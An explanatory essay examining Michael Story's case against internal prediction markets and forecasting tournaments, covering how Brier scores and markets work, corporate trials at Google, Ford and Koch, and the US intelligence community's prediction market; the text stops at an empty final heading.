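# Michael Story's case against internal prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

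## What Story claimed, and the tools he was judging

Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments are two ways to get probability estimates from a group of people. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. In a forecasting tournament, people state their probabilities directly, and the organisers rank the forecasters by accuracy once the outcomes are known. Anyone can join the public versions online. Some companies and government agencies have also run internal versions with their own staff as the forecasters, hoping to learn early whether a project will finish on time or a foreign government will fall.

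Michael Story recalled in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) that he was a university student when he answered an emailed appeal for forecasters from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He joined the Good Judgment Project, a research programme with US intelligence funding, as a volunteer and became a "superforecaster", one of the small group who stayed among the most accurate. He was later a managing director at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and then director of the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts for decision-makers.

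In late 2022 Story published *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations* on his Substack. Sempere lists it among the longer pieces of those months in *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*. Story says a discussion in The Diff, Byrne Hobart's newsletter, prompted him to write it. People often asked him why so few organisations have set up their own forecasting projects and why most of those that did have dropped them, and the post was his answer.

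His post is easy to confuse with *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), an article published a year earlier by the forecasting group Samotsvety. The article first appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It also advises companies against internal prediction markets, but it bases this advice on a review of academic work and the corporate track record, while Story argues from what he has seen as an adviser.

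### How the two tools work

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) uses the example of a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a particular date, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at $0.60. A trader who thinks the test has a 75 per cent chance of happening expects to make 15 cents by buying the contract, while one who puts the chance at 40 per cent expects to make 20 cents by selling it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody with anything left to stake thinks it worth correcting, which is why a price of 60 cents is read as a probability of roughly 60 per cent. This reading is less reliable when few people trade or they trade rarely. If only three people have traded a contract and none of them has looked at it since March, the price reflects only what they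 thought then.

Internal markets often use points instead of dollars, so the reward is a place on the leaderboard or perhaps a prize. The US intelligence agencies used points in theirs to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Samotin and colleagues. The agencies treated the market price as the traders' consensus forecast. In a small market, a buyer may not find a seller, so organisers commonly use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade.

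Participants in a forecasting tournament don't have to trade with anyone. They enter a probability, such as 70 per cent, and can change it when the news changes. In the tournament Story joined, forecasters answered about 100 questions a year in return for $250 in Amazon vouchers and the satisfaction of being right. The organisers can combine the answers into a single group forecast and give more weight to people with good records.

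The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not. Lower scores are better. Complete certainty scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, and a person who answers 50 per cent to every question always gets 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

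Some published scores are twice as large as these because Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. Under that formula, the 70 per cent forecast scores 0.18, with 0.09 each from "it happens" and "it does not happen". *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) follows a convention of halving the sum, which brings the score back to 0.09.

Squaring the error also gives people a reason to say what they think. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

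(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on what they say, and the first is zero only when they state their real belief. Someone who believes 70 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 90 per cent to sound decisive, they should expect 0.25. (A prize for first place alone can spoil this, since a forecaster who is far behind may need a reckless guess to win.)

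Calibration, which people often confuse with the Brier score, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70 per cent, about seven in ten come true. A person can be well calibrated without being useful. If 20 of 100 questions turn out to be "yes", one forecaster might say 20 per cent every time. Another might say 80 per cent on 20 of the questions, 16 of which come true, and 5 per cent on the other 80, of which 4 come true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gives no indication of which events are more likely, and the second has the better Brier score, 0.07 against 0.16. The first forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Statisticians can split a Brier score into components for calibration and discrimination,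 though Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the standard methods suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, better than a tournament's mixture of topics.

Both tools depend on resolution criteria, the rules that organisers fix in advance for deciding how a question comes out. Story's model of a good competitive question is whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental ballistic missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. The wording prevents arguments by excluding short-range missiles, intercontinental ones that blow up before passing 900 miles, and any launch in November. A careful organiser would also name whose measurement of the distance counts. This precision matters because people with points or a ranking at stake will find any gap in the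 wording, and they lose interest in a contest they think has been judged unfairly.

### The thesis and the five reasons

Story limits his claim with the words "generally" and "internal" in his title. When the leaders of an organisation ask him about setting up a market or tournament of their own, he "nearly always" advises against it. In his first reason, he grants that these systems improve accuracy but objects that "often you're only more accurate about something you care less about". An organisation gives up money, staff time and a good deal of freedom over what it can ask, and Story thinks the answers are often not worth it.

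Story contrasts this with the explanation from Samotin and colleagues, who attribute the intelligence agencies' failure to adopt such tools mainly to bureaucratic politics, uninterested decision-makers and ignorance of how accurate the tools are. He accepts that all of these hinder any new technology, but suspects that forecasters emphasize them because doing so suits forecasters. He often hears from leaders who have none of these hesitations, and he still tries to talk them out of adopting the tools.

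He gives five reasons:

1. A contest needs simple questions with airtight resolution criteria to keep its players, and those are seldom the questions that managers want answered.
2. A system that only responds to questions cannot warn anyone about a risk that nobody thought to ask about.
3. Most of what the organisation learns is about its forecasters, such as who is well calibrated and who changes their mind sensibly, and rather little is about the outside world.
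4. The software, a project lead, the prizes and the long hours of writing and checking questions normally add up to a six-figure sum at least.
5. Most people do not enjoy forecasting, so any but a very large employer will have trouble finding enough willing staff.

Only the last two points are mainly about *internal* systems, because an organisation that runs its own contest bears all the overhead and can recruit only its own staff. The first three would apply equally to a public tournament, where players also want clear-cut questions and answer only the ones they are given. Someone could therefore accept most of Story's case and conclude that organisations should be wary of forecasting contests in general, which is a broader conclusion than the one in his title.

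The reasons are also connected. An employer that is short of volunteers can make its questions more fun, but then they drift further from what the managers need. Or it can keep the managers' questions and give people paid time to answer them, which raises the cost. The second reason is different, because neither money nor enthusiasm will get a forecast on a subject that is on nobody's list. Letting staff propose questions would help somewhat, but a person with a vague worry would still have to turn it into a question with a date and a threshold before anyone could forecast it. Some of the most useful warnings probably start out too vague for that.

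Story allows two exceptions. One is for subjects on which people have strong incentives to lie, or on which strong emotions lead them into sincere mistakes. He thinks a penalty for being wrong is worth having in these cases, even if the questions are slightly off target, because it deters people who know they are bluffing and, over time, exposes those who are sincerely mistaken. His example is disease outbreaks, when institutions are busy protecting themselves and politics limits what anyone can comfortably say. The scoring arithmetic above supports him, provided that people care about their scores. An official whose career depends on an optimistic forecast may well accept a bad Brier score.

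The other exception is recruitment. An organisation can use a contest to find its good forecasters, then ask them for advice when something uncertain comes up. This turns the third reason into an advantage. Information about the participants doesn't much help a manager who wanted to know about North Korea, but it is useful to one who wants to know whom to ask.

### How strong a claim this is

Story claims that the few organisations that tried these systems have mostly abandoned them, and that the answers are often not very useful. He offers no count for either claim and does not measure how often a forecast changed a decision.

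A stronger claim that circulates under Story's name comes from a separate source, a January 2022 tweet. He wrote that, after years of forecasting and more than 1,000 questions, it was "surprisingly hard to find an example" of a forecast that changed somebody's course and brought a real benefit. A later interview, Telling the Future's *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, reproduces the tweet and presents it as the starting point for the Swift Centre. The tweet was about forecasting as a whole, not internal systems, and "hard to find" leaves room for examples that stayed private. In the interview, Story says that forecasters had to do the basic research first and that he does not think the time was wasted.

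*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, goes further than Story. It argues that forecasting has produced no tangible improvement in decisions and that charitable funders should stop supporting it. That argument is about philanthropy, while Story's advice is for a firm considering a market for its own staff. Evidence that a publicly funded research group has influenced a government, for example, would weaken the post's argument but not Story's advice.

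Story bases that advice on his own long experience as an adviser. A company whose internal market runs smoothly has little reason to consult him, so he may overestimate how often these projects fail. Samotsvety provides some independent support for his claim that they rarely catch on. It is also much surer that prediction markets fail to gain adoption than of any particular explanation, and Story's five reasons deserve the same caution. They are plausible explanations from someone who has watched these projects fail, but he has not tested them against one another.

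Story acknowledges his own stake under the heading "Talking my own book", where he describes the Swift Centre's alternative, a panel of well-calibrated forecasters who break one large topic into smaller questions themselves and explain their reasoning in writing. Leaders persuaded by the post are possible clients, and in the 2026 forum debate a member of the Swift Centre wrote that most of its earnings had come from projects done directly with organisations. Story also has reason to favour tournaments, since he made his name in one and says in the post that he is very proud of it.

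## Whether the answers are worth what they cost

### The three arguments

Story's first argument is that the questions that keep players interested are rarely the ones managers want answered. A contest can handle his example question about a North Korean missile launch, but managers want to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. Story thinks the two kinds of question "overlap a bit, but not that much", and that an organiser who wants to keep the players has to drift towards the kind that interests them.

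This argument works only if the overlap is small, which depends on the subject. One missile test reveals little about a government's intentions, but whether a factory will open by June may be the very question its manager wants answered. "What should we do?" is a harder case because a forecast can't answer it. A leader can at best learn from forecasts what is likely to follow from each option.

Even a factual question can change in meaning as the organiser makes it more precise. In their Samotsvety review of corporate markets, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) use the example of who will "control" the US Senate. The vice-president breaks ties in a 50–50 split, independents may side with a party, and some senators won't vote for their own party's priorities. The organiser can resolve the ambiguity by defining control as more than half the seats, but the forecasters may then be working on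 "a strange slice of reality".

Story's second argument is that a market cannot reveal a risk that nobody has asked about, although he thinks warnings about such risks are among the things leaders most want from forecasters.

An organisation can partly avoid this problem by asking about outcomes instead of causes. If staff trade on whether a product will ship in March, the price can fall because of a failing supplier, a resignation or a software bug, even if nobody has listed these as risks. Samotsvety cites a market at Siemens in which traders predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when, according to the usual planning tools, it could still be met. But a manager can't tell from a falling price what has gone wrong, and a danger that affects none of the listed outcomes still goes unnoticed.

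The third argument is about money. Story doesn't break down his six-figure minimum, and his list of costs leaves out the time players spend forecasting. Samotsvety roughly estimated that the wages for time spent trading at Google came to between $50,000 and $15 million, with a best guess of $1.5 million. That range is too wide to settle much, but it suggests that players' time can cost more than everything on Story's list. Some of that time may have cost Google little, since it let employees spend part of their week on their own projects.

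### What a better forecast is worth

The usual way to value information is to compare the decision an organisation makes with it to the one it would have made without it. This test is demanding, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company can pay £200,000 for a backup supplier, which would prevent a £1 million loss if the main supplier failed. The backup is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 20 per cent, because it then prevents an average loss of more than £200,000. Management believes the chance is 30 per cent and plans to buy.

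The company then runs a forecasting project and gets a better estimate. If the new figure is 25 per cent, management still buys the backup, so the forecast is worth nothing. If it is 10 per cent, management cancels the backup. The company saves £200,000 but accepts an average loss of £100,000, so it gains £100,000 on average. A project that costs £150,000 therefore needs two such reversals to pay for itself.

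A large gain in accuracy can be worth less than a small one. If management had put the chance at 60 per cent, a correction to 25 per cent would have been worth nothing, because it would not have changed the decision. A correction from 30 to 18 per cent would reverse the decision, but save only £20,000. The company also can't tell in advance which questions will produce reversals. If one in ten does, it needs about twenty questions on decisions of this size. The forecast also has to be right. If the true chance was 30 per cent all along, cancelling costs the company £100,000 on average.

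The result depends heavily on the stakes. If the supplier's price and the possible loss were both ten times as large, one reversal would save £1 million and pay for the project more than six times over. Story's cost argument therefore applies much more strongly to a charity with thirty staff than to a carmaker. He also asks what the same money would buy by "more conventional means", which is a fair question for an organisation of any size. If procurement could have learned from a phone call that the supplier was in good health, the forecasting project deserves no credit for saving the £100,000.

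### The results at Google, Ford and Koch

Some large companies have used internal markets to forecast things they cared about. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz examined trading records from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a producer of basic materials. (The 2015 journal version identifies the third company only as "Firm X".) Between 2005 and 2007, Google ran 270 markets open to all employees, many on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. In 2010, Ford invited marketing, engineering and design staff to forecast weekly sales of six models and predict which new features focus groups would like. At Koch, 57 selected employees traded between 2008 and 2013, nearly always on outside events such as commodity prices and elections.

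Google's experience counts against the strongest version of Story's first argument. Its quarterly goals already had numbers and dates attached, which did much of the work of writing resolution criteria, and the organisers covered more than 60 per cent of the goals. The tension Story describes was still present, since Google had to entertain people to encourage trading. It did this by adding markets on "fun" topics, which made up a third of the total, and could leave the serious questions as they were.

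Google also ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because a forecast drawn from the whole staff could have amounted to inside information. A company may therefore be unable to ask its most valuable questions, even when they are easy to word.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz tested the accuracy of the market forecasts by comparing them with experts' forecasts from about the same time. They used mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result. If the ratio of the market's error to the experts' error is below 1, the market did better.

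| Market | Experts' forecast | Market's error ÷ experts' error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: weekly vehicle sales | Official company forecast | 0.742 | 0.104 |
| Google: demand for products | Ranges set by product experts | 0.727 | 0.00004 |
| Koch: economic figures, several ranges | Ranges set by experts | 0.924 | 0.002 |
| Koch: economic figures, above or below a threshold | Threshold set by experts | 0.908 | 0.002 |

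The Ford comparison is the most demanding, because the company takes its official sales forecast very seriously and plans parts and production around it. The market's mean squared error was about 25 per cent lower than the official forecast's, but because the errors are squared, its typical miss was only about 14 per cent smaller. The p-value of 0.104 means that if the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The result is therefore suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the high p-value to the small sample of 78 forecasts. The Google and Koch results are much less likely to be due to chance, but the experts there were choosing ranges or thresholds for the market's own contracts and may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster.

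The markets at Google and Ford also had biases, while Koch's showed almost none. Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. After controlling for the other biases in the study, they overpriced success on these questions by about 24 percentage points. Project members and their friends were more optimistic than other traders, and prices for good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 points after a 2 per cent rise in Google's share price. Google's traders also overreacted to new information. Ford's feature markets greatly overvalued ideas with only lukewarm support among staff.

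The biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had largely disappeared by the end of the periods studied, as traders gained experience and the weaker ones dropped out. A company that ends a trial after two quarters may therefore have paid all the start-up costs and seen only the market's worst forecasts.

This evidence is about accuracy, while Story's complaint is about usefulness. Cowgill and Zitzewitz do report two cases in which a market may have changed a decision. Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped plans for a branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum because of trading in its feature market. At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that traders had been right to doubt a hiring goal that the company had missed six quarters running. Management changed its plans for the new team and met the goal that quarter, though it might have done so without the market. The researchers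 had hoped to test this by choosing at random which goals got a market, but they calculated that even Google had too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

So nobody knows how often these forecasts changed a manager's decision by crossing a threshold like the one in the supplier example. Ford's weekly sales are a more favourable case because a company can adjust its production plan by a few hundred trucks instead of making a yes-or-no decision. A slightly better forecast can therefore save a little money every week, though the study does not estimate how much.

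### The 2021 review and its critics

Yagudin and colleagues knew about these results and still advised against company-wide markets. They wrote their review for Upstart, an AI lending company that was considering various forecasting methods, and concluded that academics had overstated the benefits. In their view, an internal market has to meet four requirements:

1. It must be cheap enough to create and maintain.
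2. Its forecasts must be worth more to decision-makers than the effort of writing and answering the questions.
3. It must attract enough traders to be accurate.
4. It must not do much harm to morale or working relationships.

The second requirement is close to Story's own complaint. Samotsvety points out that forecasting sales doesn't necessarily increase them, and that a precise sales forecast is crucial only in a few industries, such as those that order parts just in time. Managers might also take the same steps to rescue a late project whatever the forecast. But the review also suggests that companies might give up a market that is well worth having, because managers might not notice if it improved decisions by 20 per cent. In the comments, one of the authors gave a 15 per cent chance that companies had mostly been wrong to stop.

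Samotsvety allowed exceptions for markets in limited settings and for questions about the wider economy, which a company could send to an outside platform. In 2021 it estimated that a tournament or a large set of questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, would cost about $1,000 to $5,000. That price is a strong argument against running an internal market on inflation or oil prices, as Koch did, but an outside crowd can't help much in predicting whether an unannounced product will be late. Yagudin would also have considered a small market among engineers on how long their work would take, since Microsoft had found such forecasts quite accurate.

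A commenter on the forum copy of the review thought it had overlooked the forecasting that already works. Accounting teams project finances, sales teams project sales and engineers estimate delivery dates, and companies evidently find this worth paying for. The commenter suggested scoring these forecasts for accuracy and trying out a contest on a small scale. A company could start with a few well-suited teams, open the contest to everyone but ask only 5 to 20 questions a year, or just use a spreadsheet or whiteboard. One of the review's authors replied that they also favoured small experiments, but had not got the impression that anyone at Upstart would put in the time.

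The objection was to the review, but it also limits what Story's cost argument can prove. A company can check last year's sales forecasts against the results without a six-figure budget. This kind of scoring doesn't need volunteers either, so the questions don't have to be fun. But it does little for a company that wants to draw on knowledge from across its whole staff, which is the main attraction of a market and the part that costs so much.

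### Can better questions close the gap?

People who design forecasting contests have also recognised the problem with narrow questions. Some months before Story's post, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock called it the "rigor-relevance trade-off" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They were writing about threats to human survival, where the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. They proposed using clusters of short-term questions, each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock had already proposed something similar for national security in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes how to break a strategic question into such parts. For North Korea, a cluster might cover missile tests, troop movements, trade with China and the resumption of talks.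 A leader couldn't judge how worried to be from any single answer, but might come fairly close by using them all.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether careful design makes forecasting questions more informative. They interviewed 21 specialists and 3 superforecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the interviews into 75 questions about earlier warning signs. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

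That is a large improvement, though from a very low base. The best question scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum on the researchers' scale, and the best one from the forecasting sites scored 0.28 per cent. "Informative" here also means that an answer would change someone's beliefs, but in the supplier example a change from 30 to 25 per cent was worth nothing. The method took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues name the labour required as a main drawback. An organisation can apparently get more relevant questions by spending more on labour, which Story already thinks is too expensive.

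Conditional questions are closer to the decisions a manager has to make. A commenter on the 2021 review suggested that, instead of forecasting sales, a company could forecast sales under marketing strategy A and sales under strategy B. In such markets, the organiser usually cancels all trades on the strategy the company doesn't choose, which makes the less likely option unattractive to trade on. If strategy B has a 10 per cent chance of adoption, a trader who spots a mistake in its price can expect only a tenth of the usual profit.

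The forecasting company FutureSearch points out in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* that conditional questions measure correlation, not causation. Suppose management would choose strategy B, a deep discount, only if sales were already collapsing. Traders would then rightly forecast low sales under B, even if the discount would help. A manager who read the two prices as the effects of the two strategies would choose the wrong one. Conditional questions can make forecasts more useful for decisions, but the organiser has to know a good deal about how the decision will be made.

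### What the public markets add

Real-money markets open to the public have grown enormously since Story wrote, and they provide some evidence on his second argument. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current internal market in 2020 and now runs FutureSearch, analysed the two large platforms Polymarket and Kalshi for the magazine Asterisk (2026). He started with about 194,000 markets, excluded subjects such as sport and cryptocurrency prices, and sorted the rest with his company's software. He considered 6,797 markets, about 3.5 per cent of the total, potentially useful if they were accurate and reached the right audience, though another person might draw the line elsewhere.

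The most successful group was the 2,821 markets that track known risks, such as a military strike or a measles outbreak. Traders had traded $3.8 billion on them, and news organisations increasingly quote the prices. Schwarz found evidence that people use these markets to monitor risks, but no evidence that the markets detect them. He had not seen a news story that originated in a prediction market. A story must already be big to attract enough traders to produce a useful price.

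Having the right question in advance didn't always help either. In December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit, traders on Kalshi gave a 3 per cent chance that weekly COVID cases in Germany would pass 35,000, but cases did. Kalshi's COVID markets averaged only $8,000 in trading, which Schwarz considers too little for their forecasts to be credible.

Schwarz is also discouraging about conditional questions, although his evidence here comes from Metaculus, where he was chief technology officer, and not from the 6,797 markets. Metaculus tried asking what would happen if a given policy went ahead, but the people who might have used the answers did not use them, and forecasters ran into technical difficulties.

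These findings apply only partly to a company's own market. Polymarket and Kalshi choose questions that people want to bet on, while an employer can choose dull ones and pay staff to answer them. An employer also at least knows which manager a forecast is for, while a public platform has to find an audience. An internal market's small size does not necessarily make it inaccurate. Schwarz found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, and Koch's 57 traders produced well-calibrated prices.

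Neither public nor internal markets can answer a question nobody has asked, but a public market also needs a story big enough to attract strangers. An internal market may need only a few colleagues who know, for example, that testing is three weeks behind and are willing to trade on it.

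## Why staff stay away and managers ignore the results

Even a few willing colleagues may be hard to find. Story thinks that most people don't like forecasting and that those who sign up for public sites such as Metaculus are unusual. The sites also share many users, so there are fewer of these people than there seem to be. Most gamblers prefer luck to analysis, he says, which is why the lottery is the most popular bet. Someone who buys a ticket on impulse is as likely to win as someone who has studied the numbers for 40 hours. Forecasting contests reward that kind of study, which few people want to do.

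### How many people take part

Story thinks a firm with 100,000 employees can cope with this because it needs only the 100 or so who are most interested. He doesn't say how many keen forecasters such a firm has. But if it has about 100, that is one employee in a thousand, and at that rate a firm of 500 would usually have none.

Google did much better. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, reported that more than 10,000 employees made more than 175,000 predictions in roughly the first year of the internal market that Google launched in 2020. Google's parent company had about 150,000 employees at the time, so nearly 7 per cent took part. At that rate, a firm of 500 would have more than 30 forecasters. That is a small number but might still be enough, since Koch got well-calibrated prices from 57.

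The US intelligence agencies also found plenty of participants for the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which they ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, according to Samotin and colleagues. One official they interviewed thought so many analysts had joined because they enjoyed it. Another had assumed the users were bored people without a real job.

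Both totals include anyone who ever took part, so a person who made one prediction counts as much as one who traded every day. The averages, about 17 predictions per person at Google and 44 in the intelligence market, don't show how the predictions were distributed. If 100 enthusiasts at Google had made 1,000 predictions each, the other 9,900 people would have averaged fewer than eight, and Story's figure of 100 keen people would be about right. A count of the people active in a typical week would settle this, but neither total includes one.

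Google also worked hard to reach its 7 per cent. Its software let people predict with one click, and successful forecasters earned badges and places on a leaderboard. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that he filled the market with entertaining questions to attract users. He also launched it during a pandemic, which gave staff something to forecast. A firm of 500 without someone like Schwarz would probably have a lower rate.

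One of the two readers who commented on Story's post had been planning a tournament in a workplace of about 100 people. Even at Google's participation rate, it would have attracted only six or seven. The reader agreed that only a minority enjoy forecasting and took the post as a reminder of how hard it is to win over a majority. A tournament can work without a majority if enough participants know something useful, but a workplace of 100 may not supply enough of them.

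### What became of Google's two markets

Google's first market, called Prophit, had no obvious shortage of traders. ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions* reported that about 1,500 employees had made 80,000 trades in two and a half years. It was the largest corporate experiment of its kind known to Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*. (Cowgill worked at Google at the time.)

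The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Mantic Monday* (2021) that Prophit wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. The end date is uncertain. Schwarz and Taylor say it ran from 2005 to 2007, but an AI-generated abstract of Schwarz's later history, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, says Google abandoned it in 2011.

The second market, Gleangen, lasted longer than most. Schwarz still called it Google's "current" market in 2026, although he had left the company in 2022. But some Google employees told Alexander in 2021 that they had seen no evidence that executives paid much attention to it when making decisions. Its most popular use was helping employees guess when they would have to return to the office.

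Alexander attributes the executives' indifference to the rules on inside information. Those rules had also kept the first market away from Google's most sensitive questions. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave the example of whether an acquisition would go through. This resembles Story's complaint about off-target questions, except that the law limited the choice of questions and the players' tastes had little to do with it.

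Google's account of its success also has a commercial purpose. Taylor was an account director at Google, and the article ends by inviting companies to discuss building a similar platform on Google's cloud service. Schwarz now runs a company that provides AI forecasts. Neither has an obvious reason to understate how many people joined, which makes Schwarz's later admissions about the lack of demand more convincing.

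### Why the intelligence agencies made little use of theirs

Samotin and colleagues, whose explanations Story considers largely "self-serving", describe the market as a severe failure. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for the market, then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders thought their job was to develop new methods, not to run them indefinitely, and the funding ended in 2020.

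Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. They approached people they knew of through forecasting projects or their own academic work, and some of these people suggested colleagues. Almost everyone agreed to talk. The researchers compared the answers with five explanations they had drawn up in advance. They counted an interview towards an explanation if any of the three researchers thought an answer was related to it, and one interview could count towards several.

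| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% | 14 |
| Doubt or ignorance about the tools' accuracy | 48% | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | 2 |

The top three explanations are well ahead of the other two, but only three people separate the first from the third. The researchers' main question was how best to turn a new forecasting project into a permanent programme, but they treated the answers as evidence of why old ones had failed. Someone who recommends finding a powerful sponsor may be giving good advice even if the old projects failed for other reasons.

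None of the five explanations was Story's own, but the closest was lack of interest, which the researchers defined as a belief that numerical probabilities are not useful for discussing foreign policy. Some of the answers in this category are almost exactly Story's complaint. Interviewee 15 said that advocates concentrated on "asking things that can be measured" and made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Interviewee 11 thought that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 per cent. Interviewee 23 found the forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant, something a policymaker means to read but rarely does.

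These interviewees might just as well have blamed the forecasts as the people who ignored them, since it is sensible for an official to leave an irrelevant forecast unread. Story cites the study as an example of forecasters making excuses, but it contains some of the best independent support for his first reason.

Most of the interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought a high-ranking "champion" could overcome it. A champion could make analysts cite the market, and 60 per cent of interviewees favoured requiring them to do so. But analysts can cite a forecast without using it, and one opponent of the requirement expected them to treat it as a box to tick. Two other interviewees wanted the questions to come from the National Security Strategy or from the National Security Council's own requests. This would address Story's complaint more directly, because somebody in power would already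 want the answers.

The evidence for bureaucratic resistance is harder to fit into Story's account, because the reasons interviewees gave would apply even to a perfectly relevant forecast. One pointed out that the market gave analysts' views equal value regardless of rank, which threatened those at the top. Another suspected that mid-level officials feared a permanent record of their mistakes.

The enthusiastic leaders whom Story mentions don't disprove this, because they contact him before they have a market. A director who likes the idea in January can lose enthusiasm by June, when staff are giving the director's favourite project a 15 per cent chance of finishing on time. Story may also never speak to the middle managers with most to lose.

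He has a point about the researchers' sympathies. All three had published work with Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project produced the other forecasting system in the study, and they find the agencies' neglect of these tools puzzling. The final version passed peer review and appeared in *Intelligence and National Security* in 2023. But Story's explanation is also convenient for him, given his work at the Swift Centre.

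### Accurate forecasts that managers ignored

Adam Siegel has probably seen more internal markets than Story has. He founded Inkling Markets in 2006 and Cultivate Labs in 2014, and both firms have supplied forecasting systems to companies and governments. In a 2026 EA Forum comment, he wrote that he had just checked the records of their work with more than 150 organisations. He said that clients that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because senior people didn't use the forecasts. None had cancelled because of inadequate software or inaccurate predictions, he wrote.

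Siegel and Story both say that participation is a common problem, but they disagree about the cause. Siegel blames culture and politics. He says he has watched organisations ignore accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates, budget overruns and competitors' behaviour because acting on them would have forced someone to admit a mistake or give up some control.

If Siegel is right about these cases, Story's first reason can't explain them, because managers care a lot about launch dates and budgets. But Siegel names no clients and doesn't say how many cases there were. He also sells forecasting systems, so he has good reason to prefer an explanation that blames the customer. A company that decided the forecasts weren't worth the money would appear in his records as one that didn't use them.

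In *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010), Chris Taylor describes a trial that the start-up Crowdcast ran for a maker of household lubricant. Employees forecast sales, the number of new customers and the price of oil at the end of the month. Leslie Fine, Crowdcast's chief scientist, said that the employees beat the company's official forecast on every measure. The head of sales, who had been there for 20 years, ignored the results, and Crowdcast didn't get the contract.

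The lubricant company cared about its sales, so a manager there seems to have rejected useful information, but the account comes from a disappointed vendor. The article doesn't say how much better the employees' forecasts were or what the head of sales thought of them, and their success in one short trial might have been luck. The company may also have concluded that a slightly better sales forecast wouldn't change how much lubricant it made.

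Another Crowdcast client shows why a senior manager might dislike such a market even when it works. A large video-game company used to have its marketing staff predict the review scores of unfinished games to help it decide which to advertise. It then asked hundreds of employees to bet play money on the scores, and their predictions were 32 per cent more accurate. The most senior participants did worst. The company wanted to remain anonymous, and Crowdcast's chief executive joked that the experiment might damage the credibility of the client's "awesome management".

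Managers who ignore forecasts may also create the shortage of forecasters that Story attributes to taste. Suppose 80 employees join a market and correctly predict that a product will be late, but no manager mentions it. Those who joined to help the company learn that forecasting doesn't help, so they stop. Perhaps 15 people who enjoy the game stay, and the manager has a better excuse for ignoring the price. Siegel makes the same connection when he asks why employees should care about forecasts their leaders don't want.

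Crowdcast's players gave this idea some support. When asked why they enjoyed the game, they most often said they believed management was listening to them through it. Story writes that most firms struggle to "maintain" engagement, which suggests at least some people were engaged at first. If they disliked forecasting, most would never have joined. But Gleangen attracted thousands of people while executives apparently took little notice, so neglect doesn't always drive employees away, at least not in the first year.

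How an organisation can rescue a failing market depends on why staff stay away. If they find forecasting dull, it can offer prizes or recruit the few who like it. If they think nobody is listening, offering a bigger prize will probably help less than having a senior manager read out a forecast and explain what the company will do about it. Siegel now prefers to put forecasts inside a broader analysis, partly because leaders find a lone probability hard to use.

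Michael Bishop, a forecasting researcher who contributed to the Good Judgment Project team, also treated Story's criticisms as problems to solve. In the other reply under the post, he called the post "a good reality check" and suggested using its observations to work out how the best organisations could do better. He disputed none of the five reasons but didn't endorse Story's advice to stay away. Like Siegel, he has a professional interest in forecasting having a future.

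### The 2026 dispute over funding

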